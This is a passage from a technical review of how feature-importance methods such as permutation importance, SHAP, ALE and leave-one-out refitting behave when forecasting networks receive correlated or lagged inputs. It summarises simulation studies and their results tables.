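The analyst can instead apply the ALE recipe to a whole channel by binning the samples by the average temperature of their windows, shifting each window so that its average matches the upper and then the lower edge of its bin, and averaging the differences in the forecast. The shift preserves the daily shape of the temperatures. The gradient version adds up the forecast's slopes with respect to the 168 temperatures. The other channels stay as observed, so a large shift can still produce temperatures that are inconsistent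 with the dew point.

If the forecaster also takes smoothed inputs, the analyst should shift the raw series and recompute the smoothed inputs from it. In the seven-day example, raising each day's value by one unit raises both means by one unit and leaves the forecast unchanged.

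## Simulation tests on networks with correlated inputs

On real data, nobody knows which explanation is right. Chamma and colleagues trained networks on brain scans and social records from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and scored the inputs by ordinary and conditional permutation. For predicting age, ordinary permutation marked 66 brain inputs as important, but conditional permutation did not mark 16 of them. The researchers couldn't tell which method was right about those 16, even from the networks' accuracy, because a method can misdescribe a network that predicts well.

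In a simulation, the researcher writes down the function that produces the outcome, draws inputs with a chosen correlation, adds noise, and trains a network on the resulting data. The researcher can then derive the correct importance scores from the function by algebra.

Most of the tests below compare scores with the function that generated the data rather than with the trained network, so their results combine errors of the method with differences between the network and that function.

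### Ten inputs with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch generated ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. The inputs are independent except for $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation is either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch drew 2,000 observations and fitted a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a linear regression. They ranked the inputs by permutation importance, repeated the whole procedure 50 times and averaged the ranks. Since $x_1$ to $x_5$ have the same coefficient and the same spread, they should tie.

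With independent inputs, all three models ranked the inputs correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still ranked them correctly, but the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$ too. Permutation importance grows with the square of the coefficient, so $x_9$ should score 1.44 times as high as $x_1$. For $x_1$ to overtake $x_9$, its score relative to that of $x_9$ had to be more than 44% too high.

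In a variation on this test, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, so that both should rank below $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. The pair then ties with $x_8$, and the correct average rank for all three is 4, counting from the least important input. The sample size ranged from 100 to 5,000 and the correlation from 0 to 0.9, with 20 repetitions of each combination. In small samples, even a weak correlation lifted the pair above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. More data removed the effect when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, more data moved the pair's average rank closer to 4, but never below 5. A year of daily forecasts from a 336-number window gives only 365 observations of 336 inputs, far fewer per input than 5,000 observations of ten.

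When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, the networks' PDP for $x_1$ also varied more from run to run, and the ICE curves deviated far from the true straight line, even though each curve was an average over 50 networks.

Hooker and Mentch also computed conditional importance and three retraining measures for the original ten-input design, using ten data sets of 200 observations. The four measures agreed on the order of the inputs, up to random variation, for all three kinds of model. They also gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ lower importance when the two were correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the unique contribution of $x_1$ is smaller than that of $x_7$, whose coefficient is half as large. In practice each measure needs at least one more model, hence the subtitle of the expanded paper by Hooker and colleagues, "There Is No Free Variable Importance".

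### How forests and networks go wrong off the data

To examine the cause, Hooker and Mentch reduced the problem to two inputs. The outcome is $y=x_1+\varepsilon$, and $x_2$ has no effect on it but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. They trained on 200 points and repeated the experiment 100 times. The training points lie along the diagonal of a square, but shuffling $x_2$ scatters them over the whole square, including two corners with almost no training data.

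A correct model gives the same prediction for every value of $x_2$. The forests did so near the diagonal, but in the empty corners the tree boxes described earlier made the forests' predictions depend on $x_2$ as well. Averaging 100 forests did not remove this dependence, so the error is a bias that every forest shares.

The networks had no shared tilt of this kind, but the standard deviation between the predictions of 100 networks trained on the same kind of data rose steeply away from the diagonal. Hooker and Mentch compare this with high-degree polynomials, which swing up and down outside the range of their data.

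Retraining a network with a new random seed changes the score, which can alert the analyst to the problem, whereas a retrained forest gives roughly the same wrong score. Averaging the forecasts of $m$ networks with independent errors would also cut the extra term in the importance to about $1/m$ of its size. But the result would describe the average of those networks, and an operator who runs only one of them needs to know about that one.

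### Mild correlation among fifty inputs

Strong correlation between two inputs is a special case. In credit and economic data, it is common for most inputs to be weakly related and a few strongly. Cickovic and Serafino tested this pattern in *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated two data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, one with independent inputs and the other with this pattern, at a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. The outcome was a linear combination of the inputs plus noise, so the coefficients gave the true ranking. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, and explained each with SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction), PDPs and permutation importance.

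They then compared each method's ranking with the true one for the top ten inputs, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Over 500 runs, the rank correlation was close to 1 with independent inputs. With correlated inputs, the median rank correlations typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and a few runs gave negative values. Some of the three most important inputs dropped out of the top ten, and inputs with little or no effect replaced them.

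Extrapolation probably isn't the whole explanation. A linear regression extrapolates perfectly when the true relationship is linear, and 50,000 rows are enough to estimate its coefficients closely unless some inputs are almost copies of others. Permutation importance should therefore recover the order of the coefficients if the inputs have equal variances. Rank correlation over ten inputs is also sensitive to near-ties, since a small error can swap two inputs with similar coefficients. The test is good evidence that a ranking from a single run can mislead, but weaker evidence about the cause. Much of the drop at a median correlation of 0.20 may come from the few strongly related inputs.

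### False positives in deep networks

Analysts often want a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an input matters at all. In 2023, Chamma and colleagues tested how often permutation methods give a false yes. They drew 100 normally distributed inputs in ten blocks of ten, with a correlation of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 inside each block. One input from each of the first five blocks drove the outcome:

$$y=x_1+2\log\!\big(1+2x_{11}^2+(x_{21}+1)^2\big)+x_{31}x_{41}+\varepsilon.$$

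The other 95 inputs add no information once these five are known, but 45 of them share a block with a driver. Chamma and colleagues trained deep networks on 300 samples, with 100 runs per setting, and counted how many of the 95 inputs each method flagged as important at the 5% level. A sound test should flag about 5% of them.

Ordinary permutation exceeded that rate as the correlation rose, while conditional permutation, in the version that shuffles only the part of an input that the other inputs don't predict, stayed at 5%. The two methods were almost equally good at ranking the five drivers above the rest. Correlation mainly made the threshold between important and unimportant inputs less reliable, so an analyst who looked only at the top-ranked inputs would have seen little sign of the problem.

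Chamma and colleagues then fixed the correlation at 0.8, reduced the number of inputs to 50, and increased the sample size from 100 to 1,000 for five kinds of outcome, including linear ones and ones with interactions. Only conditional permutation kept the false positive rate to 5% for all five. In a wider comparison with 1,000 samples, leaving out an input and refitting the model also controlled false positives, but it missed many inputs that did affect the outcome.

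Some of these false positives may be inputs that the networks used. Their scores would then correctly measure how much the networks relied on them, and would overstate only their unique predictive information.

### Path ALE against shuffling

Later tests focused on how much the scores vary between networks. Zhu and Apley compared path ALE, the importance score that links small local changes in the forecast, with permutation importance and marginal Shapley values. Their first numerical test has two inputs scattered tightly around the line $x_1=x_2$ (correlation 0.97) and the outcome $x_1+x_2^2$ plus noise. They drew 200 observations, trained a network and computed the scores, then repeated this 100 times. Cross-validated accuracy was close to the best the noise allowed.

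The table gives the square roots of the scores. The true values come from applying each method to the function itself.

| Method | True $x_1$, $x_2$ | Mean for $x_1$ (s.d.) | Mean for $x_2$ (s.d.) | Most lopsided run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path ALE | 0.29, 0.30 | 0.289 (0.034) | 0.308 (0.031) | 0.202, 0.379 |
| Marginal Shapley | 0.29, 0.30 | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.689, 0.005 |
| Permutation | 0.41, 0.43 | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.201, 0.930 |

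The two inputs are almost equally important. In one run, however, nearly all the importance measured by Shapley scores went to $x_1$, and in another the permutation score for $x_2$ was more than four times that for $x_1$. The path ALE scores varied much less, though in the worst run they still differed by a factor of almost two.

On the original squared scale, the average permutation importance is about 40% too high for $x_1$ and 60% too high for $x_2$, while the average for path ALE is within 4% of the truth for both. The earlier calculation for networks predicts an excess in this direction. Zhu and Apley say that the averages of all the methods follow the truth quite closely, which overstates the accuracy of permutation importance.

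Their other test has 10,000 observations and four inputs, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ correlate at 0.9 and $x_1$ and $x_3$ at 0.2. The function is

$$4x_1+3.87x_2^2+2.97\,\frac{e^{10x_3-5}}{1+e^{10x_3-5}}+13.86\,(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5).$$

Zhu and Apley chose the constants so that each of the four terms has the same variance. Because of the interaction, $x_1$ and $x_2$ should score equally and higher than $x_3$. The input $x_4$ does not appear in any term, so it should score zero. A neural network, a boosted-tree model and a random forest all reached a cross-validated $R^2$ of about 0.97, the highest possible given the noise. The table again shows square roots from one typical run.

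| Method and input | True function | Network | Boosted trees | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, $x_1$ | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Permutation, $x_2$ | 2.31 | 2.32 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Permutation, $x_3$ | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.01 |
| Permutation, $x_4$ | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Path ALE, $x_1$ | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Path ALE, $x_2$ | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Path ALE, $x_3$ | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
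| Path ALE, $x_4$ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For the network, permutation importance is almost exactly right. For the forest, it wrongly ranks $x_3$ above $x_2$, as do marginal Shapley values for both the forest and the boosted trees. Zhu and Apley traced the difference to extrapolation by testing the models on new data with independent inputs. On that data, the boosted trees and especially the forest were much less accurate than the network. Path ALE gave nearly the same scores for all three models.

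This test does not show that networks extrapolate well in general. The network had 10,000 observations of a smooth function of four inputs, while the networks in the two-input test had 200 observations and produced unreliable permutation scores. In both tests, cross-validation did not indicate how the networks would behave away from the data.

The comparison uses Zhu and Apley's own ground truth, which path ALE is designed to match, and omits conditional importance. Path ALE took two to three seconds per input on a laptop, compared with ten seconds to a minute for permutation importance with 50 reorderings and 12 to 40 minutes for Shapley values.

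### Networks that read a map

The simulation whose inputs most resemble a long input window comes from geoscience. *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses a map of sea-surface temperature anomalies (departures from normal) with 460 ocean cells as input. Nearby cells are strongly correlated, like neighbouring hours in a load series, and so are some distant regions.

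Krell and colleagues drew artificial maps with the correlations found in real monthly data. They defined the outcome as a sum of 460 piecewise linear functions, one for each cell, so the true contribution of each cell to each outcome is known. They created nine increasing levels of correlation by repeatedly mixing the correlation matrix with one in which every cell correlates perfectly with every other. At each level, they drew sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps and trained ten networks on each set from different random starting weights, 360 networks in all. The networks were fully connected, with six hidden layers.

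Krell and colleagues tested SHAP and a gradient method that multiplies each cell's value by the slope of the prediction, but not permutation importance. They measured the correlation between each resulting map of contributions and the true map. With 1,000 training maps, stronger input correlation did not lower the average agreement with the truth, and at first it raised it. They suspect that correlation makes the task easier to learn. But the spread in agreement grew, with a sharp jump at the sixth correlation level, where their mixing formula implies that two originally uncorrelated cells would correlate at about 0.94. At the highest levels, some explanations matched the truth better than before and others much worse. With a million training maps, agreement was high at every level.

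The spread could come from errors in the explanation methods or from the networks having learned different functions. To find out which, Krell and colleagues changed cells in the input and checked whether the prediction moved as the explanation implied. This match barely changed as the correlation rose, so they concluded that the networks differed. Their results for groups of cells support this conclusion. Running SHAP on blocks of two by two cells substantially improved agreement with the truth, and adding up the SHAP values of single cells gave almost the same improvement. The networks were dividing the same contribution among neighbours in different ways, like the forecasters $f_1$ and $f_3$.

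One weakness of this argument is that the check sets cells to zero or other fixed values, which creates unrealistic maps, as SHAP itself does. It shows that the explanations match the network's response to such maps, but not that this response tells us anything about realistic ones. Adding up single cells does not always work either. In an earlier analysis of a network that forecasts coastal fog, Krell and other researchers found that grouping the inputs differently could reverse the explanation.

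Krell and colleagues also offer a check that works when the true map is unknown. The more closely the ten networks' explanations agreed, the closer they were to the true map, so an analyst can train several networks and compare their explanations. Disagreement is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right. For example, if weight decay made every network split a coefficient evenly between two identical inputs, the networks would all agree even if the true function used only one of them.

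### Pretrained networks for tables

In the most recent test, from November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared two networks of a newer kind, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three boosted-tree programs and an elastic net, a penalised linear regression. The two networks are pretrained, and they take the training rows as context and predict new rows without updating their weights. The 48 settings combine 200 or 1,000 training rows, 10 or 50 inputs, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs of inputs, and four kinds of function, with 50 repetitions of each setting.

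Some pairs contain a real driver and a proxy that correlates with the driver but does not appear in the true function. In redundant pairs, the function uses the average of the two inputs. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen score each input against several definitions of importance. The table below gives the true values for the linear function with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients of 1. Its last column gives the permutation importance computed on the true function.

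| Input | Alone | Given all others | Shapley | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with a proxy | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| Its proxy | 0.81 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Each of a redundant pair | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy has no value under two of the definitions but does under the other two, so anyone testing an explanation method has to state which column's definition they use. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen estimate the first column by fitting each input alone, the second by leaving one input out, and the third with SAGE, which divides the model's accuracy among the inputs.

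The pretrained models were clearly better than the boosted trees at measuring an input's importance on its own. With curved functions, TabPFN-3 identified 94% of the truly important inputs and TabICLv2 identified 91%, against 77% to 85% for the trees. For an input's importance given all the others, also with curved functions, the rank correlation with the truth was about 0.81 to 0.82 for the pretrained models and 0.74 to 0.78 for the trees. The two groups did about equally well with SAGE. In one setting with 1,000 rows, 50 inputs, an input correlation of 0.9 and only interactions, the pretrained models identified 67% and 57% of the important inputs, against 75% for the trees.

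Part of the advantage may come from the procedure. The trees were refitted on fewer inputs with the settings chosen for the full set, which encourages overfitting, especially with a single input. SAGE also filled in missing values from the known distribution of the inputs, which no analyst has in practice. The study doesn't test shuffling, so it remains open how these networks behave on the mismatched inputs that shuffling creates. Its results show that a modern network can support accurate importance scores with correlated inputs when the method avoids such mismatches.

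### From rows to windows

These simulations all draw rows independently, whereas a forecaster's input windows overlap. The significance test by Chamma and colleagues assumes independent samples, so it would probably understate uncertainty on overlapping windows. Even conditional permutation could then produce more than 5% false positives. None of the simulations includes a trend or a change of season between training and testing.

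The inputs in these tests also have no order in time. Shuffling one of two correlated columns creates an unlikely pair, but shuffling one hour in a temperature record creates a spike between two ordinary hours. A network that detects sudden changes may react strongly to it. Most of the designs have correlated pairs or blocks of ten, while a lag in a 168-hour window has close neighbours on both sides. The 460-cell maps are more like such a window, but the explanations there were reliable with a million samples, more than most forecasters have. Ten years of hourly forecasts provide 87,600 windows, nearly all overlapping.

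The tested networks are mostly small or fully connected. Krell and colleagues expect that scores for single cells may work less well in convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring cells before further processing. The same concern applies to transformers that read a series in patches of several hours. Many recent forecasters also subtract each window's mean before any other step, so changing one lag shifts every value the rest of the network receives.

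## Simulation tests on forecasters with lagged inputs

Researchers can simulate a long time series with an equation that computes each new value from chosen earlier values. They can then train a forecaster on the series and check whether an explanation method identifies the lags in the equation. An early example is *Discovering long term dependencies in noisy time series data using deep learning* (2020), which generates 5 to 15 series that depend on one another at random lags of up to 250 steps. It measures how many of these lags an importance score identifies and how many of the identified lags were used in the simulation.

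### Recovering the lags of a known equation

Cardenas and colleagues tested their ghost-variable scores on 1,000 values from

$$y_t=0.4\,y_{t-1}+0\,y_{t-2}-0.5\,y_{t-3}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. They kept the last 200 values for testing and explained two models. One was a linear time-series model that an automatic procedure selected. The other was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads its window one step at a time, with nine lags as input. They also computed a Shapley version of the score.

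Lags 1 and 3 scored highest for both models. With the linear model, lag 2 stayed close to zero, though a few other lags received small Shapley scores. The LSTM got the ranking right even though it fitted less well than the linear model. Its test error was 0.70, against 0.64 for the linear model and a best possible error of about 0.57, if Cardenas and colleagues standardised the series. (The raw series has a variance of only 0.44, so on the raw scale both models would be worse than predicting the mean.)

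This equation is an easy case. The series has autocorrelations of 0.42, −0.04 and −0.52 at lags 1, 2 and 3, so an analyst could pick out the two lags in the equation from a plot of the autocorrelations alone. A harder test would be $y_t=0.95\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, where lag 2 correlates with the outcome at 0.90 but adds nothing once lag 1 is known.

Their second equation keeps the same three coefficients and adds the last three noise terms, with weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The automatic procedure selected a linear model with five lags, and lag 2 received a small but noticeable score. This score is correct even though the coefficient of $y_{t-2}$ is zero, because a forecaster never observes the noise terms and has to infer them from past values. Rewriting the equation in terms of past values alone gives coefficients of 0.60, 0.28, −0.70, −0.03 and 0.26 for lags 1 to 5, and the scores should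 be compared with these. The LSTM's scores followed the rewritten coefficients more closely when they were based on the rise in error instead of the change in the forecast.

In a third, non-linear equation, each value depends on lags 1, 12 and 13, and the sign of the value twelve steps back decides which of two sets of coefficients applies. The automatic procedure chose a linear model that contains only those three lags, so model selection had already identified them before any scores were computed. The result for the convolutional neural network is more informative, because it took 48 lags as input and lags 1, 12 and 13 also stood out in its scores. Replacing a missing lag with the network's own one-step-ahead prediction gave clearer results here than replacing it with a regression on the other lags.

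These cases each use one simulated series, so they don't show how often recovery would fail. The same scores matched the expected lags less closely on a real series of monthly airline passengers. Lag 9 received a moderate score, although the standard model for that series gives it almost no role.

Errors in such tests can come from the network or from the explanation method. To isolate errors from the method, *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (Tunyi, 2026) applies the explanation methods directly to the equations that generate the data, instead of to a network. The equations are linear, so the size of each coefficient gives the correct importance of the corresponding channel and lag. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the correct one.

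| System | Feature ablation | Dynamask | WinIT | TimeSHAP | KARMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 series, 1 lag | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 series, 2 lags | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 series, 3 lags | 0.26 | −0.09 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 6 series, 3 lags | −0.07 | −0.32 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 8 series, 4 lags | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Dynamask learns which inputs it can hide without changing the prediction. KARMA, Tunyi's own method, sorts each value into two or three levels and tabulates the model's output for each recent history.

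The low scores for feature ablation probably come from how the benchmark applied it. The earlier algebra for linear models implies that ablation should rank the inputs by their coefficients, at least if the series have similar spreads. TimeSHAP, which also replaces values with a baseline, did well on the smaller systems. Tunyi left out another method, integrated gradients, because it would have returned the exact coefficients.

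### Drivers at known positions

*TempShap* uses artificial data in which some of the correlated channels drive the target. Each window has 24 time steps and eight channels in two blocks, and the channels in a block share a common signal. In one version, the target is the average of one channel at positions 8 to 10 plus the average of a channel from the other block at positions 16 to 18, with added noise. The researchers trained a small LSTM on these windows and compared several explanation methods. For each of the two driving channels, they computed the average position in the window, weighted by the importance scores. The correct values are 9 for the first channel and 17 for the second.

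| Method | What receives a score | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap | each channel at each step | 9.4 | 16.4 |
| Graph-based Shapley variant | each channel at each step | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| PAX-TS | each channel at each step | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | groups of channels over segments | 13.0 | 11.5 |

PAX-TS, which changes one small part of the input window at a time and records how the forecast changes, found the positions of both drivers. Shuffling single values, the simplest method in the comparison, also found them. Methods that score a whole channel or a whole stretch of time cannot give a position for each driver, and GroupSegment-SHAP put the two drivers in the wrong order.

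It did so well because the design makes the common signals independent from one step to the next, so the value at position 9 does not help predict the value at position 10. A network that reads the wrong step learns nothing useful, and training corrects it. Training gives much weaker guidance when the series is smooth. If neighbouring values correlate at 0.99, a forecaster that reads the neighbour of the true driver misses only 2% of the variance the driver explains. The network can therefore settle on the wrong lag with almost no loss of accuracy, and an explanation that correctly describes the network will then disagree with the lag planted in the simulation.

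### Credit for inputs that can replace each other

Another experiment in *TempShap* uses two channels that are equally noisy copies of the signal that drives the target. The researchers compared the credit each method assigns to the two copies with the loss of accuracy when both are missing.

| Correlation of the copies | Replacing one input at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% ± 3 | 104% ± 8 |
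| 0.80 | 42% ± 8 | 109% ± 10 |
| 0.20 | 84% ± 32 | 72% ± 47 |

The one-at-a-time results are close to what algebra predicts. Suppose both copies have unit variance and correlation $r$, and the forecaster gives each the coefficient $b$. Setting one copy to its mean raises the squared error by $b^2$, so the separate scores sum to $2b^2$. Setting both to their means raises it by $b^2(2+2r)$. The separate scores therefore cover a share $1/(1+r)$ of the joint loss, which is 51%, 56% and 83% for the three correlations. Shapley values recover the rest of the joint loss because they average over cases with and without the other copy.

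Grouping inputs did not always improve how credit was assigned. The researchers computed exact Shapley values for whole channels, removing a channel's complete history at once. The two nearly identical channels together received an average of 347% of their joint value, with a standard deviation of 124 percentage points over ten runs, and the split between them varied from run to run. Shapley values must add up to a fixed total, so the remaining channels received large negative credit. The researchers suggest that removing one channel's whole history while its nearly identical copy remains pushes the input window far from the training data.

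Accounting for substitutes also changes which inputs look most important in real forecasters. In 27 runs on weather, transformer-temperature and exchange-rate data, the researchers deleted inputs in order of importance and tracked the loss of accuracy. When they replaced deleted inputs with their means, the Shapley ranking, which accounts for substitutes, beat the ranking from one-at-a-time deletion in 26 runs. When they used values that fit the remaining inputs, it did so in only 11. The results therefore show that the Shapley ranking is better at finding inputs whose joint replacement by the mean reduces accuracy, but not that it is better at finding important inputs in general.

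### Unstable rankings of single lags

Smooth series also make importance rankings change from one training run to the next. *Collinearity-aware Explainability for Time-series Forecasting* (Pizarroso Gonzalo, 2026) studied this on artificial series with known drivers, using a random forest, an LSTM and a Transformer in the style of Informer, a network designed for long input windows. SHAP rankings of single lags were unstable after small refits of all three models. Adding up the scores over blocks of neighbouring lags made the rankings more stable, and for tree models it raised the rank correlation between refits by up to 0.23.

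A linear example shows why grouping helps. Suppose two neighbouring lags have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95. In a least-squares fit, the sampling variance of the difference between their coefficients is $(1+0.95)/(1-0.95)=39$ times that of their sum, so its standard error is about six times as large. A small change in the training data can therefore reverse the importance ranking of the two lags while barely changing their combined effect.

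Pizarroso Gonzalo also reports more overlap between the top-ranked inputs after grouping, but part of this gain may arise because overlap by chance is higher when there are fewer items to rank. Two random choices of five lags out of 168 share 3% of their members on average, compared with 29% for two random choices of two days out of seven.

Deleting inputs gave similar results. Removing a handful of top-ranked lags barely changed the AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates events from non-events, whereas removing all the lags of a true driver lowered it substantially. Pizarroso Gonzalo reasonably takes this as confirmation that correlated lags are redundant, but the number of lags deleted also matters. Suppose a forecaster spreads its weight evenly over 24 nearly identical lags. Setting three of them to their mean changes the forecast by an eighth as much as setting all 24, and the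 squared error rises by only 1/64 as much. The top-ranked lag in such a forecaster is no more important than the others, and a low score for each lag is little evidence of how important the 24 lags are together.

### Shuffling in blocks

The Comillas benchmark also compared two ways of shuffling. Ordinary permutation moves each value separately, which turns a smooth temperature record into noise. Blocked permutation shuffles contiguous stretches of the series, so the values inside each stretch stay in their original order. *infomeasure-rs* (2026), a software library for measuring dependence between series, includes this procedure and recommends a block length that reflects how long the autocorrelation lasts.

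The blocks should also be long compared with the input window. If the blocks are one week long, almost every 168-hour window contains a join between two unrelated weeks. With four-week blocks, only about a quarter do. Donor swaps avoid joins, but both methods break the links between channels.

Pizarroso Gonzalo found that blocked permutation gave more conservative and more reliable estimates than ordinary permutation, but blocked permutation does not always give lower scores. The table covers a series in which neighbouring hours correlate at 0.9 and the correlation decays geometrically with distance. It gives the mean squared change in the forecast for two simple forecasters, in units of the variance of the series. The calculation excludes windows that contain a join between blocks.

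| Forecaster | Shuffle single hours | Shuffle long blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Latest value minus the one before | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| Average of the last 24 hours | 0.55 | 1.01 |

Shuffling single hours creates large jumps between consecutive values, so it exaggerates a channel's importance to a forecaster that reacts to changes. The shuffled values also average out over a day, which hides the channel's importance to a forecaster that uses the daily mean. Shuffling blocks of consecutive hours keeps both the jumps and the daily averages at realistic sizes.

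Blocked permutation also changed how the inputs ranked in seasonal series. Suppose a forecast is the sum of one value from each of two channels. Channel A has a daily cycle with variance 4 and irregular variation with variance 1, and channel B has only irregular variation, with variance 3. Ordinary shuffling gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 6. If the blocks are whole days that start at the same hour, shuffling them preserves the daily cycle, so A's score falls to 2 while B's stays at 6. The lower score suits an operator who wants to know what A adds beyond the time of day. But if the forecaster has no clock input and gets the hour from channel A, a score of 2 understates how much it relies on that channel.

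### Smooth series with daily and weekly cycles

The most realistic simulation comes from Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. They generated 120,000 two-week samples of artificial hourly load and trained networks to forecast the second week from the first. The load has daily, weekly and annual cycles and is lower on holidays. It also depends on temperature, which changes so slowly that neighbouring hours correlate above 0.99. The inputs include the month, weekday and hour, along with two channels of noise.

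Hertel and colleagues' own network, SHAPformer, is a Transformer trained with random parts of its input hidden. It can therefore forecast from any subset of the inputs without replacement values, which makes it possible to compute exact Shapley values for groups of inputs. They compared its explanations with several explanations of other networks. The errors below are average differences from the correct importance of each input, in percentage points.

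| Explanation | Network explained | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | SHAPformer | 1.6 |
| WindowSHAP, whole channels and days | standard Transformer | 5.4 |
| PermutationSHAP, single values | standard Transformer | 8.0 |
| Built-in importance weights | Temporal Fusion Transformer | 8.0 |
| KernelSHAP, single values | standard Transformer | 11.1 |

The three networks forecast almost equally well, with root mean squared errors of 0.059 or 0.060, so one could not tell from their accuracy that the explanations would differ. Grouping the inputs and drawing each group from real data reduced the error from 8.0 to 5.4. This agrees with the Comillas results, but more than half of the error remained.

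The comparison favours SHAPformer in how the correct answers were computed. Hertel and colleagues applied SHAP to the program that generated the data and kept the replaced inputs consistent with the known ones. For example, they did not redraw the calendar when last week's load was known, because the load reveals it. These answers are true to the data in the sense discussed earlier, whereas PermutationSHAP and KernelSHAP draw replacements without regard to the other inputs. Some of their error therefore arises because they estimate a different quantity, and Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation true to the network could differ from their benchmark.

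SHAPformer itself underestimated the month's importance, as the month's effect is comparable to the noise. Although its explanations were closest to the truth on artificial data, its importance scores varied more between training runs on real German load data. Their average standard deviation over five runs was 1.6 percentage points, against 0.4 for WindowSHAP on the standard Transformer.

### What the designs leave untested

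Hertel and colleagues score whole channels and days, so their experiment doesn't test whether a method can find a single lag in a smooth series. Designs that plant single lags mostly use easier inputs. Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025), in *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*, built eight data sets with drivers at chosen lags and channels. Some drivers lie at neighbouring lags, such as 71 to 77, and others are scattered between lags 1 and 95. Four of the sets favour recent lags and four favour older ones, which can expose a method that is biased towards recent values. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) uses inputs closer to real load. It gives each channel its own level, scale and 24-step cycle, chooses at random which channels carry a driver in each window, and compares explanations with the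 planted drivers without altering any inputs.

No published forecasting simulation appears to vary the amount of smoothing while keeping the drivers fixed. Hooker and colleagues raised the correlation between two inputs from 0 to 0.9, but those inputs are not ordered in time. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) includes series whose neighbouring values correlate at 0.9, but the task is classification and the correlation is fixed.

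The nearest evidence on smoothing comes from images. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) hides small shapes in noisy pictures and compares plain noise with noise blurred by a Gaussian filter. In most cases, explanations of the networks were less accurate and more variable with blurred noise. The suggested reason is that blurring correlates background pixels with pixels inside the shape, so a network can use the background to subtract noise from the shape. Background pixels then receive importance although they contain no signal. The same could happen with a smoothed temperature channel, where a network may use one lag mainly to cancel noise in another.

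A forecasting version of the test would have to specify whether the target depends on the raw or the smoothed series. If the researcher generates the target from the raw series and gives the network only smoothed inputs, the network must undo the smoothing, as in the example of the two seven-day means, and its coefficients may become very large. If the target depends on the smoothed series, neighbouring lags become nearly interchangeable, and which of them the network relies on may be arbitrary. The two designs would test different failures, and a forecaster that uses both raw and smoothed temperature could have both.

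Researchers could build parts of such a test with *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), although the package is designed for classification. It generates backgrounds ranging from independent noise to a random walk and records where each signal lies. Baer warns that a network can score well by exploiting accidental differences in the artificial data instead of the planted signal. Smoothing could introduce such differences, for example by changing a channel's variance or blurring a planted signal into the steps around it. Researchers would therefore need to check what the trained network uses before treating a mismatch with the planted lag as an error in the explanation.

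## Retraining tests that remove an input and fit the model again

Operators can test an explanation by training the forecaster again without an input and measuring how much accuracy it loses. They rarely know the equation behind their data, so they can't check the explanation against the truth as they could in a simulation. Both models forecast from the kind of data they were trained on, so the result doesn't depend on extrapolation.

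### Ways of refitting

The simplest procedure, which statisticians call LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), is to remove one input and refit the model. Hooker and Mentch compute the loss on the training data, where removing an input from a least-squares fit cannot reduce the error. Loss on a later test period matters more to a forecaster, and there the score can be negative. The smaller model can have the lower loss because it has fewer weights to fit to noise.

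Removing a useless input and refitting the model can greatly reduce the test error. Suppose ordinary least squares predicts load from a week of hourly loads and a week of hourly temperatures, 336 inputs in all, and temperature has no effect. With 365 independent, normally distributed samples, the expected test error is 13 times the noise variance. Refitting without the 168 temperatures reduces it to about 1.9 times the noise variance. Temperature therefore gets a strongly negative score even though it has no effect. Weight decay and early stopping reduce this problem in neural networks.

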